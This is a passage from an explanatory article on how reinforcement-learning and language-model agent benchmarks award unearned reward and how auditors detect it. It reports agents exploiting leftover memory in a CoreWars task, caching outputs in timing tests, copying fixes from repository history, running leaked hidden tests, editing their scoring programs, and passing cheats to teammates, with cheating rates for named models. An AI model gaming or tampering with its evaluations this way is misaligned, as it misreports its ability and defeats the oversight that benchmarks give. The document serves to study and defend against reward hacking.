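The fixed rhythm beat both algorithms on Swimmer but was far behind SAC on the other tasks. Its score of 1,241 on Hopper is only about 240 more than a Hopper earns by standing still for a whole episode. The normalized scale doesn't show this because Raffin and colleagues set its bottom with a random policy, and a Hopper that moves at random soon falls over.

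The search used reward to find the fixed rhythm, so the rhythm is not a no-learning baseline. On Swimmer, the score depended heavily on the timing between the joints. When Raffin and colleagues forced both joints to move in time with each other, the best score they found was −82. The rhythm is a useful baseline for testing whether an agent has learned to respond to what it senses. A score of 240 on Swimmer is no evidence that an agent has learned to do so.

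Unlike the Brute's sequence, the rhythm does not need the environment to repeat exactly. Raffin and colleagues tested this on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55, but on the real robot its jerky commands produced only 0.04 metres per second, while the fixed rhythm reached 0.36. Broken or noisy sensors did not affect the rhythm, whereas SAC's performance dropped quickly when one sensor became unreliable. When trained with noise, SAC learned to ignore that sensor, which showed that the sensor was unnecessary.

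Pushing the robot affected the rhythm, and it has no way to recover from a fall. A simple controller converts the target positions into forces by comparing them with the actual positions and speeds of the joints. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, as it usually is on real robots, but it means that the system as a whole used some feedback.

### Agents that fail at easier games

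Sticky actions prevent an agent from relying on an exact sequence, but it can still rely on other things that never change during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. They altered the games by overwriting parts of the console's memory as they ran. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one version of Freeway, for instance, all the cars stand still.

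Although the agents had trained for 200 million frames with a sticky-action probability of 0.25, they did much worse on the altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. Delfosse and colleagues subtracted a random policy's score, measured separately on the original and altered versions, so the losses are not due to a change in how many points random play earns.

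In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball was travelling towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, the agents' performance fell. The agents were reacting to the screen, but they had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

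People handled altered games better than the agents did. More than 120 volunteers each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, then played an altered version. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they could keep learning during the test, while the agents could not, and they always played the altered version last, when they had practised most. Still, people's extra practice would not explain why the agents' scores fell so far.

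The volunteers also did noticeably worse on one game, Ms. Pac-Man, after a change to the maze. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that no longer worked. If the second explanation is right, people also memorise when it is possible to play a game that way.

Memorisation has also affected tests of robot models that receive camera images and written instructions. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success fell to 0.0%. Models kept making grasping movements when an irrelevant object replaced the target, and nonsense instructions did not change their behaviour.

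*RageVLA* (2026) concludes that strong LIBERO models "have learned to replay trajectories", and finds that even the revised test, *LIBERO-PRO*, can hide this. *LIBERO-PRO* averages a model's scores over all the changes, but two of them leave both the layout and the task as they were, so a model that repeats its training movements still scores well on those. *RageVLA* therefore also reports an average over only the changes to positions and tasks.

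### What a memorised sequence has taught the agent

The Brute learns in the ordinary sense, because its score improves by remembering which actions earned reward. Its success is therefore a learned exploit, which a no-learning baseline cannot detect. Freezing the policy doesn't help detect it either, because a frozen sequence earns the same score in a deterministic game.

The Brute has learned that one list of button presses earns a certain number of points from one starting state, but not what to do if an enemy appears slightly further to the left.

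Hausknecht and Stone ask whether an agent that memorises many deterministic games can count as general. The Brute needs no information about any specific game and did well on dozens of them, but this shows only that its search method is general. Each sequence it finds is useless in every other game, and nearly useless in the same game after a small disturbance. Machado and colleagues add that the method is unlikely to work elsewhere, because in most problems of interest an agent can't reproduce an exact series of events.

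Factory robots repeat fixed movements all day because engineers make sure that each part arrives in the same place. Memorising is sensible for that job, and a test with sticky actions would penalise a robot for lacking an ability it doesn't need. The test should vary the conditions that will vary when people use the agent.

Asking what must stay the same for an agent to keep its score also gives a more precise description of what it has learned. The Brute needs every frame of the game to stay the same. The walking rhythm needs roughly the same robot shape and ground, and the Pong agents need, among other things, the opponent to keep following the ball.

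## Customer-service tasks passed by an agent that does nothing

Doing nothing earned the best score in a few Atari games and in AgarCL's virus game because an idle player loses no points. In τ-bench, a test for language-model agents, doing nothing can count as completing the task.

τ-bench has 165 customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a particular request. The agent talks to this customer and has tools for reading and changing a database of bookings or orders. It also has a policy document that sets out the company's rules. It has to find out what the customer wants, whether the rules allow it, and which changes to make.

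Many different conversations can lead to the right outcome, so τ-bench scores the outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a reference copy that contains the correct changes. In some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text. If $D$ stands for the contents of the database and $R$ for the set of required texts, the agent passes when

$$D_{\text{final}} = D_{\text{reference}} \quad \text{and its messages contain everything in } R$$

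A pass earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

This scoring works well when the customer needs a change to the database. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring program on recorded runs. A successful run scored 1, but it scored 0 after they corrupted one of its database changes. A run with a wrong answer in place of the required text also scored 0.

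But if the agent should refuse the request, the reference database is identical to the starting one. If the task has no required text either, both conditions hold before the agent does anything.

### A refund for a non-refundable ticket

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and turn the customer down. The task has no required text, so very different agents get the same result:

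| What the agent does | Database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses | Unchanged | Pass |
| Ends the conversation without a word | Unchanged | Pass |
| Looks up the wrong booking and gives up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Tells the customer, falsely, that the refund is on its way | Unchanged | Pass |
| Cancels the flight and refunds the ticket | Changed | Fail |

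Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that stops immediately on every task. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50) and 6.0% of the retail tasks. The agent contains no language model, so all of this reward is unearned. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, had passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

An agent that outputs all the data in the database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Its additional passes over the do-nothing agent came from tasks whose required text is trivial (such as "4") or appears word for word in the database. The scoring program checks only whether the text occurs somewhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that lists every possible answer passes.

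Researchers often report τ-bench results as pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task $k$ times in a row. Most agents score lower as $k$ rises, but the idle agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for any $k$ because it does the same thing every time. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task on each attempt would have a pass^4 of 24% and a pass^8 of 6%. A pass^8 of 30% on the airline tasks is therefore worse than the idle agent's score, though it might look respectable for such a demanding measure.

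### Two counts of the retail tasks

Zhang and colleagues also looked for retail tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. They found 5 out of 115, or 4.3%, compared with the 6.0% that Zhu and colleagues reported a year earlier. Neither paper explains the difference.

The two groups appear to have used different sets of tasks. Zhu and colleagues reported pass rates of 6.0% for the agent that does nothing and 9.6% for the agent that outputs everything. With 115 tasks, seven passes would be 6.09%, which rounds to 6.1%. Cutting off the extra digits would give 6.0%, but it would also turn 11 passes (9.57%) into 9.5%. A set of 500 tasks, for example, would fit both figures, since 30 passes are exactly 6.0% and 48 are exactly 9.6%.

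Somebody may also have corrected some of the retail tasks in the meantime. Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the benchmarks as they were at the time. Either way, an idle agent passes roughly one retail task in 20, so the problem is much smaller there than on the airline tasks.

### What a score of 50% can mean

Suppose an agent passes 50% of the airline tasks, or 25 out of 50. An idle agent would pass 19 of the 50 tasks, which we can call free, and fail the other 31. To find out how well the agent does on those 31, let $s$ be its overall score, $f$ the share of free tasks, $p$ its pass rate on the free tasks and $q$ its pass rate on the rest. Then

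$$s = fp + (1-f)q \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{s - fp}{1-f}$$

The overall score doesn't determine $p$. The value of $q$ can range from (0.50 − 0.38)/0.62, or 19%, if the agent passed all the free tasks, to 0.50/0.62, or 81%, if it failed them all. The agent may therefore have passed anywhere from 6 to 25 of the 31 other tasks.

A real agent can fail a task that an idle agent always passes. It might give in to a customer who insists on a refund, or misread the rules and cancel a booking it should have left alone.

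Subtracting the no-learning baseline from the score gives 12 percentage points, which is the worst case of 6 tasks, because subtraction assumes that the agent passed every free task. Zhu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that the flaw inflates measured performance by 38%. This is true of an idle agent, whose score should have been 0, but an agent that wrongly grants every request gains nothing from the free tasks.

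The table applies the same calculation to other scores. The 58.8% is one agent's accuracy on Princeton's leaderboard *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*. Two other agents on that leaderboard scored 35.6% and 32.0%, below the idle agent's 38%.

| Tasks | Reported score | Score minus baseline | Possible pass rate on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (38% free) | 35% | −3 points | 0% to 56% |
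| Airline (38% free) | 50% | 12 points | 19% to 81% |
| Airline (38% free) | 58.8% | 20.8 points | 34% to 95% |
| Retail (6% free) | 50% | 44 points | 47% to 53% |

Subtracting the do-nothing agent's score from the GPT-4o agent's score gives a negative number, even though the GPT-4o agent may have passed more than half of the tasks that required a change. On the retail tasks, the possible range is so narrow that the correction makes little difference.

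Two agents with the same score can also be good at different things. Suppose agent A passes all 19 free tasks and 6 of the others, while agent B passes 4 free tasks and 21 of the others. Both score 50%, and subtracting the baseline leaves both with 12 points. But B completes 68% of the tasks that require a change, compared with 19% for A. B also makes an unwanted change in 15 of the 19 free tasks, while A makes none.

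Publishing the result for each task would settle the matter, because anyone could then count the passes in each group. The results should cover several runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a test of one agent on 15 retail tasks, two results changed and the score rose from 73% to 87%. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* already shows how consistent each agent's results are on every task. For the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, readers would also need the conversations, since a pass does not show whether the agent refused for the right reason or got stuck.

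### Restraint as a skill

One could object that the refusal tasks measure something important. A customer-service agent that refunded every ticket would be unacceptable, and applying a rule correctly while a customer argues against it takes some skill. An agent that does nothing may pass these tasks, but nobody would deploy it.

τ-bench has good reason to keep its refusal tasks, because without them an agent that granted every request could score well without ever checking a rule. Whether passing one is evidence of skill depends on what kind of unskilled agent we compare with. A pass is strong evidence that the agent doesn't simply grant every request, since an agent that did would always fail. But it doesn't rule out that the agent was idle, lost or confused, because doing nothing also earns a pass.

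One repair is to pair each refusal with a similar request that the agent should grant. For example, two customers ask for the same refund, but only one has a refundable ticket. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. The table shows how this affects different policies, assuming that errors on the two requests are independent:

| Policy | Correct refusals | Correct grants | Average | Both correct |
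|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Grants everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Decides by coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Checks the ticket, with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Adding matching requests without scoring them in pairs would still give the idle agent a score of 50%. Paired scoring penalizes competent agents harshly, because an unrelated mistake in either conversation makes them fail the whole pair.

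Another fix is to require a correct explanation. The agent would have to tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable, so an idle agent would fail. But if the scoring program only searched for the word "non-refundable", an agent that printed the whole database might pass, and one that wrote "your ticket is not non-refundable" would pass too. It would be safer to make the agent choose one reason from a fixed list. With ten reasons, random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

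Designers can also write tasks in which the agent must change the database after refusing a request. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's rules forbid. The agent has to explain this and offer to cancel the booking instead. The customer accepts, so the reference database contains a cancellation, and an agent that does nothing fails.

### Empty work that earned marks

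An agent that does nothing also passes 4.4% of the tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on realistic copies of websites. Some of WebArena's questions have no answer, and the correct response is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these responses accepted a blank reply as correct. Using a language model to grade explanations in τ-bench could therefore bring back the same problem, unless somebody first tests the grader on blank replies.

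The argument about restraint doesn't apply when a task asks for a piece of work. One task in WildClawBench was to summarise a chapter of a book. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this case in the audit they describe in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. When they rescored the submission with the validity check enforced, its score fell from 1 to 0.

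The error lay entirely in the scoring, and the agent had not exploited anything. Shao and colleagues recommend that a benchmark award points only to valid submissions. This single case shows how wrong a score can be, but not how often such errors happen.

A validity check helps only if it covers the content of a submission. Zhang and colleagues found a related fault in ComtradeBench, their own test of how well agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scoring program graded the form of a submission and never compared its records with the true ones. An empty data file scored 0.648 out of 1 because its metadata and activity log were tidy, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. Submitting an empty file would have revealed that missing records could earn credit, but it took a file of plausible invented records to show that false ones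 could earn as much as correct ones.

### A checklist for benchmark designers

To help designers avoid such faults, Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The rest covers how designers report results. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten.

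τ-bench satisfied four of the eight outcome checks that applied to it. It failed the other four because some reference answers are empty, trivial changes to the database can succeed, listing every answer works, and the search for required text ignores words like "not". It met six of the 13 reporting standards.

τ-bench met all ten standards for task validity, even though Zhu and colleagues' introduction uses the idle agent's 38% as an example of poor task validity. One of the standards is that the benchmark has no exploitable implementation faults. WebArena lost that point because an idle agent passed 4.4% of its tasks, but τ-bench kept it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) also cites the 38% as a failure of task validity. The disagreement matters little for repairing τ-bench, but it shows that two people using the checklist could mark the same fault differently. Each item is also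 worth one point, regardless of how much the fault distorts the scores.

The most useful item for detecting unearned reward is the last one in the reporting part, which asks designers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA got the point, for reporting the results of a search engine. An idle agent needs no language model, so running one costs almost nothing.

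Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into web applications. Among other faults, it had counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the database had not executed it. The revisions reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### What later versions changed

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds technical-support tasks for a telecoms company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the customer and the agent can use tools in these tasks. An idle agent should do badly when a customer has a fault that needs fixing, because the starting state is wrong. But letting customers use tools doesn't change how a benchmark scores a refusal, so the airline and retail tasks would still need a separate fix.

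Princeton has removed faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Its *Benchmark* page for the 50 airline tasks says that 24 have known problems, such as wrong reference answers, contradictory rules and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton now bases its main results on the remaining 26, and its *Benchmark* page for this cleaned set says that every measure is recalculated from scratch.

Removing these tasks does not necessarily lower the idle agent's score, because an idle agent can pass a refusal task that has a correct reference answer and a clear description. If all 19 tasks the idle agent passes were among the 24 that Princeton removed, it would now score 0%. If none of them were, and the scoring stayed the same, it would score 19 out of 26, or 73%. Some agents on Princeton's leaderboard score around 80% on the cleaned tasks, which could be far above the idle agent's score or only slightly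 above it.

Newer benchmarks still use the original scoring method. *When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026) introduces one with up to 1,000 tasks in ten domains. In each task, the agent builds an on-screen form for the customer to fill in, and it passes if the final database exactly matches the reference. An agent that does nothing would therefore pass any task whose correct outcome is no change, unless the designers added another check.

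## State left over between runs of language-model agents

In the earlier cases, resets gave agents something they had not earned, such as an upright body or a database that was already correct. A reset can also leave behind state from one run that affects the score of the next.

Core War is a game in which two programs share a simulated computer memory and each tries to make the other crash. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, includes a CoreWars task in which the agent has to write one strong program for it. The test plays the program against each opponent for 100 rounds in a row. Shao and colleagues found that part of the memory kept its contents from round to round, and that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 exploited this. Its program alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, counted the wins for each, and used the more successful one for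 the rest of the match.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of opponent. Strategy A wins 90% of rounds against the first kind and 10% against the second, and strategy B does the opposite. A program that tries each strategy five times wins about 5 of the first 10 rounds. After that it almost always picks the right strategy and wins about 81 of the other 90 rounds, for a total of 86. The table compares it with two programs that ignore the memory, averaging over both kinds of opponent:

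| Program | Wins out of 100, memory kept | Wins, memory cleared each round | Wins, new opponent each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays strategy A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tries both, then keeps the better one | 86 | 50 | 50 |
| Wins 80% of rounds against any opponent | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the memory kept, the switching program outscores the strong one, even though each of its two strategies loses badly to half the opponents. Its score shows only that one of the strategies suits the test opponent, which is little evidence that the agent can write a strong program.

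Core War provides this memory on purpose, so finding an opponent's weakness over 100 rounds would be a legitimate way to win a tournament with the same format. The task, however, was to write a single robust program. Shao and colleagues add that the program would not generalize to a different opponent. This may be too strong, since the program could try both strategies again in a new match. It would lose its advantage if the test cleared the memory or changed the opponent after each round, and Shao and colleagues recommend both.

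### Outputs reused in timing tests

Timing tests can also leave results behind. Testers often give a program a few warm-up runs before timing it. If every run has the same input, the program can save its result during the warm-up and return it during the timed run. Shao and colleagues constructed a case in which an agent, asked for a fast routine, wrote one that did this. The timed run took about 0.009 milliseconds because the program only looked up the saved result.

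Saving results is normal programming practice, so the code does not look suspicious. It would be a good solution if users often repeated the same input. The score is misleading because the test repeats inputs that users would not.

This has also happened in tests not designed to provoke it. Many of these tests involve kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write kernels, found 67 submissions (1.6%) that saved correct results during the correctness check and returned them during the timing test. It rejected 14.5% of submissions for exploits of all kinds. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reuse results between test batches while researchers were training it to write faster kernels.

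A program can benefit from leftover results without trying to exploit them. *Kevin* (2025) reports such a fault in KernelBench, a popular kernel benchmark. The test ran a correct reference program immediately before the agent's kernel, which then received memory that still held the reference program's output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already in memory. By the same logic, a kernel that calculated nothing might also have passed and received an unearned reward. The researchers fixed the fault by running the agent's kernel first.

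In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and speed up kernels. The company reported that the system could improve on the standard versions about 75% of the time. Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the claimed speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana AI issued a correction, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), in which it credits an outside reader and explains that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The fault described in *Kevin* would fit this description.

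*Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that the average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when Sakana AI excluded contaminated tasks in a follow-up paper. Since a speed-up of 1 means no improvement, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Leftover outputs probably account for only part of the drop, because the follow-up paper also describes kernels that worked on the tested inputs but failed on others.

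### Repository history that contains the fix

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software. The agent receives a public project's code as it was before programmers fixed a particular bug, and tests check the agent's repair. The programmers' fix is no longer in the current files, but a copy may remain in the project's version history.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the SWE-bench Verified benchmark as an example of what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information that the designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation. Programmers read a project's history to find the cause of a fault, but they can't find a fix there that nobody has written yet.

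Shao and colleagues describe two cases from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. In one, the agent downloaded the public project, found the fix in its history and copied the files. In the other, the agent's workspace still contained the finished fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran the tests and confirmed that its files were identical to the official ones. Clearing the workspace would have prevented the second case but not the first, because the first agent got the answer from the internet.

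### Tracing a score back to a shortcut

An answer can also lie in an agent's workspace without affecting its score. In July 2026 Shao and colleagues introduced HackDetect, an audit method that separates shortcuts that were merely available from those that changed a result. They look for a chain of evidence: the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the scoring program gave misleading credit for the result. (They also count a score as misleading if no agent exploited anything, as with the empty book summary in WildClawBench.)

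HackDetect works from the stored records of finished runs:

1. A program searches each record for possible evidence, such as an agent opening a private file. It deliberately selects too much rather than too little.
2. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, judges each piece of evidence. It sees the task's rules and the score, and can read more of the record, but it can't run any code.
3. The auditors check the judgement against the original record, including whether every event and file that the model cited exists.

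Two tasks from AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering problems, show the difference between having access to an answer and using it. In one, the expected results of a database operation were stored where the agent could read them, but the agent ignored them and wrote a working program. In the other, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient way to sort 16 numbers, but it submitted a solution that was already public and got full marks.

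If a fair comparison is available, Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. A program calculates the difference, so the language model does not have to estimate it.

An audit of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks found evidence of exposure and reward hacking in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of scientific research tasks, and in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. The Frontier Science agents mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. No other set of runs had a rate above 21.7%, and five sets had no cases.

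Of the 960 runs, 494 passed, and 331 of those passes (67.0%) were suspect. The percentage does not measure how often agents tried to copy.

The 66.7% figure represents 24 of AutoLab's 36 tasks and counts every task with an exposed shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. Shao and colleagues describe seven of the 24 individually. Of these, only the sorting task has a confirmed exploit, and one of the other six had a fault that could force a score of zero. Their separate count of 352 runs with misleading scores appears to exclude AutoLab, since it equals the audit's 431 positive findings minus AutoLab's 24 and 55 from runs they had preselected as suspicious.

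Of those 352 runs, 303 involved published answers and only six involved faults in the scoring procedure, the category that includes persistent memory in CoreWars and reused outputs in timing tests. Such faults seem rare, but Shao and colleagues rate them among the hardest to detect, so the audit may have missed some.

### Errors by the language-model judge

To check the judge, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from a source paper, 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer, and none of the 3 in which the agent had answered from memory. About 94% of the judge's flags were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the runs with copying.

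The true rate of copying on Frontier Science may therefore be higher than 67.0%. If the judge catches 76% of copied answers and wrongly flags 17% of honest ones, the true share $x$ satisfies

$$0.76x + 0.17(1-x) = 0.67$$

which gives about 85%. This is only a rough estimate, because the 17% comes from just 12 runs.

The audit flagged none of the 820 runs in the five sets without cases, so the judge's false-alarm rate there must be far below 17%. A rate of 17% would make the method nearly useless on a benchmark where few agents cheat, since most flags would be wrong. The judge also agreed with all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. That sample included agents that had opened a protected file but had not used it.

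The judge can still miss a new kind of shortcut if the first search does not select evidence of it. It may also have assessed its own work, since GPT-5.5 produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science runs.

### Where the inflation figures come from

Shao and colleagues report inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on five comparisons:

| Case | Inflation | Source of the comparison score |
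|---|---|---|
| Empty book summary in WildClawBench | 1.00 | Same submission, rescored with its validity check enforced |
| EdgeBench task with a scoring loophole | 0.859 | Scores published by EdgeBench's designers |
| EdgeBench task whose feedback revealed hidden targets | 0.835 | Scores published by EdgeBench's designers |
| Causal-discovery task whose data order gave away the answer | 0.621 | Data without the revealing order |
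| Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs with less overlap with the source paper |

These cases are not a random sample, because Shao and colleagues could use only cases with a defensible comparison score. They built the causal-discovery case themselves, and EdgeBench's designers had already noticed and published the other team's two cases. People are more likely to notice a fault that changes a score a lot, so the range shows how large the inflation can be but not how large it usually is. Shao and colleagues therefore don't average the five figures or apply them to whole benchmarks.

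The Frontier Science comparison is less direct than the others. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a difference of 0.447. Shao and colleagues describe this difference as the effect of removing access to the answer, but the averages come from different runs. Some of the gap could be because the agents that found the paper were more persistent or had easier questions. Rerunning the same agents on the same questions with the paper blocked would separate these effects.

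What $G$ measures also depends on how the auditors remove the shortcut. Rescoring an existing submission, as they did with the empty summary, shows how wrong that score was, while rerunning the agent without the shortcut shows how far the score overstated the agent's ability. If an agent copied a software fix but could have written one itself, rerunning it would give an inflation of 0, even though the original run was poor evidence of that ability.

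None of the five comparisons covers the CoreWars program. Running the same program again with the memory cleared between rounds would give the missing score. In the worked example, the program's share of wins would fall from 0.86 to 0.50, which means the leftover memory had inflated it by 0.36.

### Planted shortcuts

Experimenters can plant a shortcut and measure how often agents take it, instead of auditing for shortcuts that nobody intended. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small machine-learning tasks. In each, an agent tries to improve its score on a public test, and the researchers also score its solution on a hidden test where the shortcut doesn't work.

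The rows of data in one task belong to groups, much as several purchases might belong to one customer. The value that the agent has to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term depends on the features $x$ and is learnable. The second is a random offset for group $e$. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate the offset by averaging a group's known values. The hidden test contains new groups, so the averages are useless there. In a second task, near-copies of the test rows are hidden in the training data.

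In the third task, the answers are coin flips, so honest accuracy is 50%. An agent can still raise its public score by making many attempts. The smallest version has 20 public test rows. A set of random guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 rows (75%) right, but the best of 100 independent sets has an 88% chance.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents and used language models to judge the runs. The judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with groups, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

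These rates include more than deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to count solutions that resulted from "ordinary optimization" and failed on the hidden test. Averaging by group is a standard statistical method, and in half of the runs nobody had told the agents to avoid it. In the other half, the prompt warned against exploiting overlapping groups and similar shortcuts. The rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it, and the 54.0% is better evidence that agents ignored what they were asked to do. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

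The hidden test provides a check that does not depend on interpreting an agent's behaviour. On the two tasks that measured prediction error, runs classified as reward hacking had a median error 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 for the others. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap does not independently confirm their accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the judges favoured models from their own company, and found no significant bias in either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. A judge from a third company gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. These results make it less likely that HackDetect's judge was lenient towards GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 is a different model and the task also differed.

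*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids language-model judges by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This works only for the planted shortcuts, so finding something like the persistent memory in CoreWars would still require an audit.

### Locking the evaluator

Agents that can edit their workspace may also be able to edit the program that scores them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) tested two protections against this. One calculates the score with a clean copy of the scoring program outside the workspace. The other stops the agent's training program from reading the test data.

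They first used scripted attacks that always tried to change the scoring program and read the test data. They then gave language-model agents the ordinary goal of improving the score, with no instruction to cheat:

| Protection | Scripted change to scoring works | Scripted use of test data works | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked scoring program | 0% | 100% | 0% |
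| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents tried to change the scoring program in about half of the ordinary runs. Locking the program stopped these changes from affecting the score. None of the ordinary agents tried to read the test data, so blocking access to it made no difference to them. The lock increased the median running time of ordinary runs by 25–31%, but the full protection added only about 2% when an agent made no changes.

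The 50% rate is a weak guide to how often agents tamper in general. Atinafu and Cohen used two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, and two types of agent in equal numbers. The rate would be exactly 50% if one type always changed the scoring program and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the program as an attempt, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. The finding about locking is more reliable because it follows from how the protection works, since an agent can't change a score by editing a copy of the program that nobody uses.

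To prevent the inflated scores in CoreWars and the timing tests, the testers needed to clear the memory between rounds and use new inputs for each timed run. Locking the scoring program would not have helped, because the agents did not modify it.

### Cheats that pass from one agent to another

Teams of agents often share a record of their work, so a cheat can outlast the run that produced it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

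After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when Vaid gave them a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. To remove the influence of an earlier run, experimenters would therefore have to clear each agent's memory as well as the shared record.

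### Cheating rates of current agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

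More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
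| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance could not plausibly explain the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

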